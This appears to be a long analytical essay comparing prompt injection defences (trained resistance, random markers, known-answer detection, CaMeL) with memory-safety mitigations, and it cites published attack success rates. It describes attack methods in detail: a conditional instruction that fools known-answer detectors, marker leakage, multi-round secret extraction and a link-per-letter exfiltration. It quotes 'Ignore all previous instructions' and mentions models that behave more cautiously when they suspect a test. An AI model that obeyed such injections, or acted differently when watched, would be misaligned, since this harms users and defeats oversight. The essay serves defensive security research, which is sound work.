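ASLR chooses new addresses for each process, or at worst each time the machine starts, whereas a trained model has the same weights for every user. An attacker can try thousands of messages on their own account, or on their own copy if the weights are public, and send only the one that works. If that message succeeds in 30% of attempts, sending it to a million users of the same assistant would succeed about 300,000 times. A single guess against 16-bit ASLR on each of a million machines would succeed about 15 times. The real rate for the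 message would vary because users have different emails and settings, but nobody chose those differences at random to keep them secret. Attacks can also transfer between models. Both papers cite earlier work on "universal" suffixes, strings of tokens that make several models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

Shared weights have one advantage for defenders. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, whereas the Blaster and WannaCry worms spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed an available patch.

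It is less clear what the company would put in the replacement. A programmer can remove the call to `gets` because no correct program needs to write past the end of a buffer. But a language model is meant to follow instructions, and the same sentence may be legitimate or malicious depending on its source. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is fine from the user but an attack if it comes from a document. Sometimes even the source isn't enough to tell which it is, because a user may ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says.

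Developers can train a model against a known attack, but they can't point to the line of code that contained the mistake or check that every variation now fails. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" kept overriding developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. *Prompt Injections and a demo* (2024), a post on Frederik Braun's blog, argues that developers should remove whole classes of bugs deeper in the technology, as compilers can for memory errors. On this view, giving more weight to the developer's part of the prompt is still a probabilistic defense.

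People also receive orders and attempted tricks through the same channel, and they resist most of the tricks. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the till. The worker would refuse, relying on experience and judgement rather than a separate channel for instructions. Trained resistance therefore looks more promising in this comparison than in the one with memory corruption. The comparison also suggests a limit, since a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. The essay calls prompt injection unsolvable with present models, but also says nobody knows whether a model with one shared channel could be immune.

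Defenders also know much less about how strong trained resistance is. They can calculate that guessing a canary with 56 random bits takes 2^55 attempts on average, but they have to measure trained resistance by trying attacks and counting how many succeed. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the kind of attacks tested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The difference from canaries is smaller than it looks, however, because the figure of 2^55 doesn't allow for attackers who guess one byte at a time.

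Failed prompt injections are also harder to notice than failed memory exploits. A wrong guess at an address usually crashes the program, but when an injection fails, the assistant may summarise the email as the user asked. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and a failed tool call may reveal them. This works only if they refine their attacks on the defender's system, and an attacker with their own account on the same service can do most of that there.

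### Prompt defences that use a secret

A few prompt defences rely on a random value that the attacker doesn't know, which makes them the closest counterparts of ASLR and canaries. They grew out of a simpler defence in which the developer puts a marker before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Hines and colleagues found that such markers roughly halved the success rate of a simple attack on GPT-3.5. They recommended other methods that worked better and warned that an attacker who learned the markers could easily defeat the defence by inserting their own. A false end marker works like the extra quotation mark in SQL injection.

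Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore choose the markers at random for each request. If there are n possible pairs of markers and the attacker guesses one, the chance of success is

```
P = 1/n + (n-1)/n × p
```

where p is the chance that the attack works even though the guess was wrong. With 100 pairs and p at 5%, the attack succeeds 5.95% of the time. With a million pairs it would still succeed 5% of the time. More randomness reduces only the first term, and p quickly becomes the larger one. For an overflow that has to run through a canary to reach the return address, p is practically zero.

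The value of p depends on how the model interprets the markers, not on how easily an attacker can guess them. Wang and colleagues found that long markers with words such as "BEGIN" worked best, while markers made of emoji never brought p below 10%, perhaps because the model treated them as decoration. They produced 84 good pairs of markers by repeatedly varying the best ones and testing the variants against 20 strong attacks. With these markers, 1.8% to 8.2% of attacks succeeded on four models, but the attacks came from a fixed collection and didn't adapt to the defence.

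Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the 84 pairs with a new pair for every request. Each marker contains 96 bits in random-looking characters, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded anyway.

| Attack | Model | Markers from the pool of 84 | New markers each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling and urgent tone | Llama 3.3 70B | 88 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
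| Altered spelling and urgent tone | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Instruction split into pieces | Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Several techniques combined | Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The new markers clearly helped Llama, but secrecy can't be the main reason. Each attack used the same text in every run, so even with the old pool it could have contained the right marker only occasionally. Llama probably treated the new markers as a clearer boundary. The difference on DeepSeek was small enough to be chance. The first attack succeeded 38 times in 100 on both models without the secret.

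Other tests of marked text suggest the same. Nasr and colleagues got past one version of Spotlighting, Hines and colleagues' family of methods, more than 95% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's version as using the same two marks for every document, so this didn't test whether keeping the marks secret helps. But the attacks that worked were of the same kinds that worked with no defence. One common technique presents the attacker's task as a step that the assistant must complete before it can do what the user asked, and this needs no false marker. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines another version, which inserts a marker every eight characters. This version worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of the malicious instruction.

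These secrets also leak easily. When Dorzhiev and Liu's attack text included an instruction to repeat the markers, the model did so in all 30 runs, with both old and new markers. Each request has its own markers, so a leaked pair is useless in later requests. But as with re-randomised addresses, that doesn't help if the attack uses the secret within the same request.

Known-answer detection, the defence most like a canary, has this weakness. Before the assistant reads a document, a second model receives the document with an instruction to repeat a random string, such as "DGDSGNH", and ignore everything else. If the string is missing from the answer, the second model has probably followed an instruction in the document, and the system rejects the document. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the second model to be especially easy to mislead, so that it would react to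 more attacks. They reported almost no false alarms and a miss rate of at most 7% on existing attacks. They assumed that the attacker could know everything about the detector except the string, which they compared to a secret key in cryptography.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around the defence without learning the string. The injected text tells whichever model reads it to follow any instruction to repeat a string, and to carry out the attacker's task if there is no such instruction. The second model has been told to repeat the string, so it does, and the document is passed as clean. The assistant then reads the document without that instruction and carries out the attacker's task. In some tests, the detector caught almost none of these attacks. Training the second model to be easily misled made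 detection worse, because the model followed the attacker's conditional instruction more reliably.

StackGuard's check is machine code that compares two numbers, and the attacker's input can't change what it does. To pass the check, the attacker has to learn the canary and write it back. In known-answer detection, the model that holds the secret also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can get the model to supply the secret instead of having to learn it.

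## Measured resistance of trained models to prompt injection

Several AI companies now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their new models, so we can compare trained resistance with the odds of guessing a stack canary or an address randomized by ASLR.

### How developers train it

Wallace and colleagues formalised an early method, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above anything that arrives through tools, such as web pages and emails. The training data includes examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text. For these, the target answer is the one the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction.

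Preference training also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. SecAlign, by Chen and colleagues, starts from inputs that already contain an injection and pairs each one with two answers. The good answer does the user's task, and the bad answer obeys the injection. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

```
loss = -log σ( β × [ log(P(good)/P0(good)) - log(P(bad)/P0(bad)) ] )
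```

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P0 is the probability it gave before this training began. σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the bad answer less likely.

Both methods rely on attacks prepared in advance, and a model may learn to recognise little else. Newer training therefore includes an opponent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra learned to resist such an attacker's injections while still completing legitimate tasks. Without the requirement to complete tasks, a model could do well by ignoring every document it was given. The model still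 learns only from attacks that the opponent can generate.

Companies usually add safeguards outside the model as well, such as a classifier that scans incoming text or a check on each tool call. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training as a separate layer from safeguards that act while the model runs. A test with both in place measures the whole product, so testers have to switch off the other safeguards to measure the model's trained resistance.

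### Success rates after one attempt and after many

Many of the published figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents, and builds its benchmarks from the contestants' attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, analysed one of these contests. The 464 attackers made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attacks succeeded against every model.

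The table gives rates for models released between November 2025 and autumn 2026. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the coding figures for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection (IPI), meaning injections in material the agent reads while it works. The last row comes from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

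| Model | Test | Outside safeguards | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older benchmark | unspecified | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | off | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | off | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | on | | 57.1% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | off | 7.03% | |
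| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | on | 2.09% | |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan IPI, Anthropic's tests | unspecified | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan IPI, Anthropic's tests | unspecified | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, Anthropic's tests | unspecified | | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan IPI, OpenAI's tests | unspecified | | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan IPI, OpenAI's tests | on | | 8.5% in 15 |
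| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | unspecified | | 2.3% in 15 |

Progress is clearest where one company ran two generations of models on the same attacks. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in July. The rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-5.5 (20.8%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). On OpenAI's set of attacks, however, the rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Astra had safeguards enabled, and if Sol did not, training accounts for only part of that fall.

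Comparisons between the companies' own reports are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, probably because the attacks differed. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed reports that Anthropic's test used 1,130 across 28 scenarios. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Comparisons over time are also limited, because Anthropic dropped Gray Swan's older benchmark when its models had nearly stopped failing it, and OpenAI retired two of its own tests for the same reason.

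The two coding results are also hard to compare. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, but an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 7% of single attempts. The rates alone don't show whether the later model was less resistant or the attacker was stronger.

OpenAI's internal tests show a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold drop, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. Astra's training used the GPT-Red approach, so some of the difference may come from familiarity with that kind of attacker. OpenAI's jailbreak tests used an attacker that had not produced training data, but it describes no such precaution for the injection tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns against reading OpenAI's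 percentages as the probability of a breach in real use.

Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids some of these difficulties by testing many companies' models in one place. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. All of these models read instructions and data as one run of text, so the range suggests that training can make a very large difference without changing that design. Some of the gap may come from safeguards that companies run around their own hosted models.

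### What a 1% success rate amounts to

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is about as hard as guessing a secret with log2(100), or 6.6, bits of entropy. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With a 16-bit secret that changes after each guess, the chance is only 0.15%. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% corresponds to about nine bits. To match 16 bits, its rate would have to be 0.0015%.

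The published figures make it possible to check the assumption of independence. If each attempt had the single-attempt chance of success whatever happened before, the later rates should have been those in the last column:

| Model and test | Attempts | Measured | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | 99% |
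| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan IPI | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan IPI | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

(The last two predictions are rough because the published single-attempt rates have only one significant digit.)

Every measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, and the gap is wide after 100 attempts. The most likely reason is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attackers can never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%, after one attempt, 34% after ten, and 63% after 100. These figures match the rates for Opus 4.5 almost exactly. Three measurements are too few to prove that the scenarios divide this neatly, and a smoother spread of difficulty might fit as well. Any such spread pushes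 the later rates below the prediction, because further attempts add little in scenarios that attackers have already broken and may never succeed in the hardest ones.

This is less comforting for someone who runs an AI agent than the lower average suggests. In the example, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one of the weaker scenarios succeeds 99.96% of the time, and the agent's owner doesn't know which group their use belongs to. With ASLR, everyone who runs the same program on the same system gets the same number of random bits, so an average describes each of them fairly well.

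Each attempt on the Gray Swan IPI benchmark uses an attack from a stored collection that contestants wrote earlier, and nobody improves the attacks based on how the model responds. A real attacker would probably learn something from 15 failures, so the chance of success could rise from one attempt to the next.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences using attackers that could learn in this way. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to choose the next attack. Some used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Others used reinforcement learning or had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with prizes for human attackers.

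The 12 defences were of four kinds:

- Three trained the model: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a version of the preference training described above.
- Three changed the prompt, including Spotlighting and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Four were filters that try to detect attacks.
- Two, including DataSentinel, relied on information the attacker didn't have.

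The attacks succeeded against all three trained defences, which is strong evidence against treating the success rate of a fixed set of attacks as the rate an adaptive attacker would achieve. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attacker would succeed against Opus 5 or Astra, because the trained defences were research methods applied to open models, and following gradients requires the model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for these models.

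*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) shows how long an adaptive attacker may need. The researchers put three secrets into the system prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them through ordinary conversation. In each round, the attacker sent ten attacks, then reworked the five that had revealed the most and tried other strategies from a library of more than 40. The researchers tested nine configurations, one with no defence and the others with prompts, filters or combinations of these. None involved training the model.

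The unprotected model revealed all its secrets within 25 rounds. Among the defences tested one at a time, a filter on the user's input lasted until round 39, written rules against revealing credentials until round 49, and markers around the user's text until round 84. A prompt that ranked the system's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and a prompt that stated the rules at both the start and the end lasted until round 277. In every case the attacker got almost nothing for a long time, then most or all of the secrets in a single round. Someone who stopped testing the prompt with repeated rules after 2,000 attacks would have thought it secure.

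Two configurations with a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in what Deep and colleagues count as 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. They conclude that ordinary program code, not the model, should enforce security. That is sensible advice, but the zero supports it less than it appears to. The filter blocked any answer that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring counted a secret as leaked only if the answer contained it letter for letter. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, the answer could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak.

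Swept AI's study also reports that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of its own results doesn't fit this. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none revealed a secret. Several weak defences together lasted at least 500 rounds, although each had failed alone in fewer than 300. Swept AI sells tools for checking such defences, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models can't protect themselves.

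Deep and colleagues tested three commercial models with their normal safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds. Each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Sonnet may have lasted longer because it resisted better or because it attacked worse. The attacker was also the user, as in a jailbreak, and the system prompt did not forbid revealing the secrets, so these results are weak evidence of whether the models would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

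Attackers can also reuse attacks developed on one model against another. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, attackers broke every agent they faced, and about one chat in 25 produced a violation. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. An expensive or closely watched model may therefore face attacks developed on a cheaper one.

### The price in usefulness

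Training a model to resist prompt injection can change its answers, whereas a stack canary slows a program down without changing the output of a correct one. For example, a customer might ask for a Spanish translation of some product reviews, one of which tells the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. The model can obey that sentence, translate it or leave it out. A test that counts only successful attacks scores translating the sentence and omitting it as equally good, although omitting it deprives the customer of part of the text, and the customer may not notice.

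*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026), a summary of work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to tell these outcomes apart. In one task, the model must list the universities a document mentions, and the researchers add a question to the document asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question writes "California". One that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

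The researchers built 1,168 examples of this kind from translation, editing, extraction and counting tasks, and tested 48 configurations of models and defences. Security is the share of planted instructions that the model didn't carry out. Fidelity is the share whose content the model kept when the task required this.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
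| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

No configuration scored high on both measures. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look equally secure on the smaller Llama model, but they lead it to handle planted instructions very differently. Of the 574 planted instructions that the undefended model obeyed, the model with SecAlign treated 54% as data and dropped 37%. With DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially optimised tokens to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, it treated 27% as data and dropped 60%.

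The security scores in this test are based on harmless stray questions, such as one about Stanford, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A model might answer such a question to be helpful but refuse to forward invoices. SecAlign's 99.3% comes from fixed questions of this kind, and Nasr and colleagues broke SecAlign and other trained defences with adaptive attacks.

The loss of fidelity may be avoidable. The researchers gave a SecAlign model further preference training that ranked treating the planted text as data above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%. Earlier training seems never to have taught the model to prefer keeping the text over dropping it. These tests used the same kind of harmless question, so it is unclear whether the retrained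 model resists determined attackers as well as the original does.

How much the lost text matters depends on the job. For a translation service, following some injected instructions is probably more acceptable than dropping sentences. An agent that makes payments should drop a suspicious sentence if acting on it could move money.

### Whether a low rate is worth having

An attacker who hides an injection on a web page usually gets only a few attempts at each visiting agent. If 1,000 agents each read the page once, a success rate of 17.8% gives the attacker 178 victims, and a rate of 0.2% gives two. Attackers who want any victim they can get may decide that two are not worth the effort.

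In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, took this as a sign that AI companies' training makes attacks much harder, but said it doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The assistant also had written rules against obeying emails, so training may not be the only reason the attacks failed.

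Google suspended the email account because of the flood of messages, so repeated prompt injection attempts can attract attention, as repeated attempts against ASLR do. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 20% success rate needs three or four emails for about an even chance of success. At a 1% rate they need 69, and the failed emails remain in the victim's inbox. The attacker can avoid this exposure by practising on their own account first.

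An automatic check that misses some dangerous commands can still be safer than asking users for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that replaces most approval requests with such a check. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Both figures cover dangerous commands of any cause, not just prompt injection, but they suggest that asking people to approve every step protects them very little.

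Auto mode is also the best example of how a low attack success rate can mislead. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack it with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) thinks the original number was reported honestly but that buyers interpret it much too broadly.

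Rehberger's attack began when a user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The site refused the agent's first request, so the agent tried another tool and received an archive file. It unpacked the archive but declined to run the program inside. It then wrote and ran its own small script in the unpacked folder, where the script loaded a malicious file that the attacker had named after a standard component. A commenter pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this isn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker.

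That objection is correct, but it doesn't much help the machine's owner. The attack resembles the data-only attacks that get past control-flow integrity, because the agent pursued only the user's request while the attacker changed the environment it worked in. Training a model to ignore other people's instructions doesn't prevent this.

The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent ones would be, because they were repetitions of 72 scenarios. If they had been independent samples of everything an attacker might do, zero successes would put the true rate below 0.42% with 95% confidence. If repeating a scenario mostly gives the same result, the limit is about 4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, which is also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% on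 similar ones. Neither the 4% nor the 2.3% limit covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't include.

Tests may also overstate a model's resistance if the model is more careful when it suspects a test. A stack canary check does not have this problem, because it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

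Test scenarios may also be easier than real work. In late 2026 the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company claims that attacks in its benchmark succeed against leading models more often than those in any other. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI risk, so it benefits from reporting high success rates, just as model developers benefit from reporting low ones. Still, longer tasks give an attacker more places to put an injection and more steps at which to influence the agent.

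The harm a given attack success rate allows depends mostly on how many hostile messages an agent reads and what happens when one succeeds. When Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% against an adaptive attacker, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described this as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Even at 0.2%, an assistant that reads 1,000 injected emails a year would obey about two of them. The result is two bad summaries if the assistant can only write summaries, but two may be far too many if it can also send the company's files to outside addresses. Willison still advises against using these systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

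## Whether prompt injection has an equivalent of a memory-safe language

Some researchers have tried to build such limits into the agent, rather than rely on people to follow Willison's advice, so that certain injections fail even if they fool a model completely. Such a design would be the closest counterpart to a memory-safe language.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans the work and can use tools, but never sees text from outsiders. The other reads that text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, developed the idea into a system called CaMeL.

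### One email task through CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Bob's address is somewhere in the user's latest email. The planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
message = read_latest_email()
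address = ask_reading_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

1. The planning model writes the whole program before anything opens the email, so nothing in the email can add another line.
2. An interpreter runs the first line and tags `message` as untrusted.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags `address` as untrusted too, because it came from `message`.
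4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an order to forward the last ten invoices. The reading model may follow it, but it cannot forward anything. A cleverer attacker would write that Bob has a new address and give their own. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that, under the 2023 design, the assistant would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL catches this because the address still has its tag when the interpreter checks the policy.

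CaMeL doesn't check whether a text is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the reading model writes one and the interpreter displays it. An attacker can use the email to put false bank details for a supplier into the summary, and the user may then pay the wrong account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a PDF contains an instruction to send the file to an outside address. The instruction could appear in the summary, and the user might follow it.

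Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also warn of side channels. If a secret number sets how many times a plan opens a web page, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the visits.

### How much work still gets done

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, though the size of the drop varies between tests. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks. The model completed 61.9% of them without protection and 30.9% under CaMeL, while the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded fell from 41.5% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026) also reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

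Both tests come from developers of competing defences, who have a reason to show CaMeL's drawbacks. Hu and colleagues also gave the planning model three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten, which they say lowered the result from about 35%. Debenedetti and colleagues, who have the opposite incentive, report a much smaller loss in the revised version of their paper, where CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A stronger model probably explains part of the difference.

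The choice of planning model seems to matter a great deal. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. Results varied widely between planning models, but replacing the model that reads the screen hardly changed them. Better planning models may therefore recover some of the lost tasks without changing the design.

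Planning is hard in this setting because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. An average AgentDojo plan had 52 lines of code and four branches, compared with 213 lines and 40 branches for the computer tasks. The protected agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as unprotected agents and kept up to 57% of the unprotected agents' performance. But the 57% counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and someone whose agent books flights can't let it try five times and keep the best result. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%.

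Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like CaMeL, because a careful company would make an unprotected agent ask for approval before every consequential action. Under that rule, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without interrupting anyone. Microsoft's FIDES, which also tags data, finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies, finished 59.1%.

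This is a good argument for companies that approve each action, but many people no longer work that way. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Compared with an agent that seldom asks for approval, a design that can't complete some tasks again seems to give up a lot of usefulness.

### Comparison with a memory-safe language

Rust's guarantee covers every memory access outside code marked as unsafe. CaMeL's basic guarantee, which Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity, is narrower. An attacker can't add an action to the plan or change its logic, but can still influence the values that decide which branch of the plan runs. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

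Control-flow integrity has the same gap, so it misses the attack on an SSH server's login variable. CaMeL's tags and policies can close much of this gap for a tool such as `send`, whose purpose is clear. Policies are much harder to write for clicks, since the same click might log the user in or delete a file, so Foerster and colleagues left them out.

CaMeL removes the weakness from the planning model by keeping the attacker's text away from it, but the model that reads that text is as easy to fool as before. In that respect, CaMeL is more like a mitigation than like Rust.

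The guarantee can still be precise enough to prove. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) contains computer-checked proofs about 25 small example agents. It compares each agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the copy.

According to one theorem, a monitor can secure an agent against injections that each trigger a single action by permanently removing every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds if the attacker sees only the content and order of messages, not their timing. If the agent reads an email while it still has its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send a message before the monitor removes the tool.

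Dongol's proofs concern leaks, so they don't cover an injection that makes the agent do damage without revealing anything. They also exclude agents that choose each action as they go, because such agents have no fixed plan to compare with. A monitor that blocks every action would count as secure, so evaluating one also requires measuring how many tasks the agent completes.

Programmers can write almost any program in Rust with little need for unsafe blocks, but CaMeL's reported completion rates on AgentDojo range from about 30% to 77%. Its fixed plan works worst when the next action depends on what the untrusted text says, as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often on such requests than on requests that name the action, so the tasks CaMeL handles worst are also the ones that most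 need protection.

Rust's designers wrote its safety rules once for all programs, but CaMeL requires someone to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

A program can perfectly enforce a flawed policy. Anthropic let its chat assistant open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into an address. But the assistant could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told the assistant to find the user's profile by following the letters of their name. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer to him. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the assistant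 follow such links, a change that is much easier to check than a retrained model.

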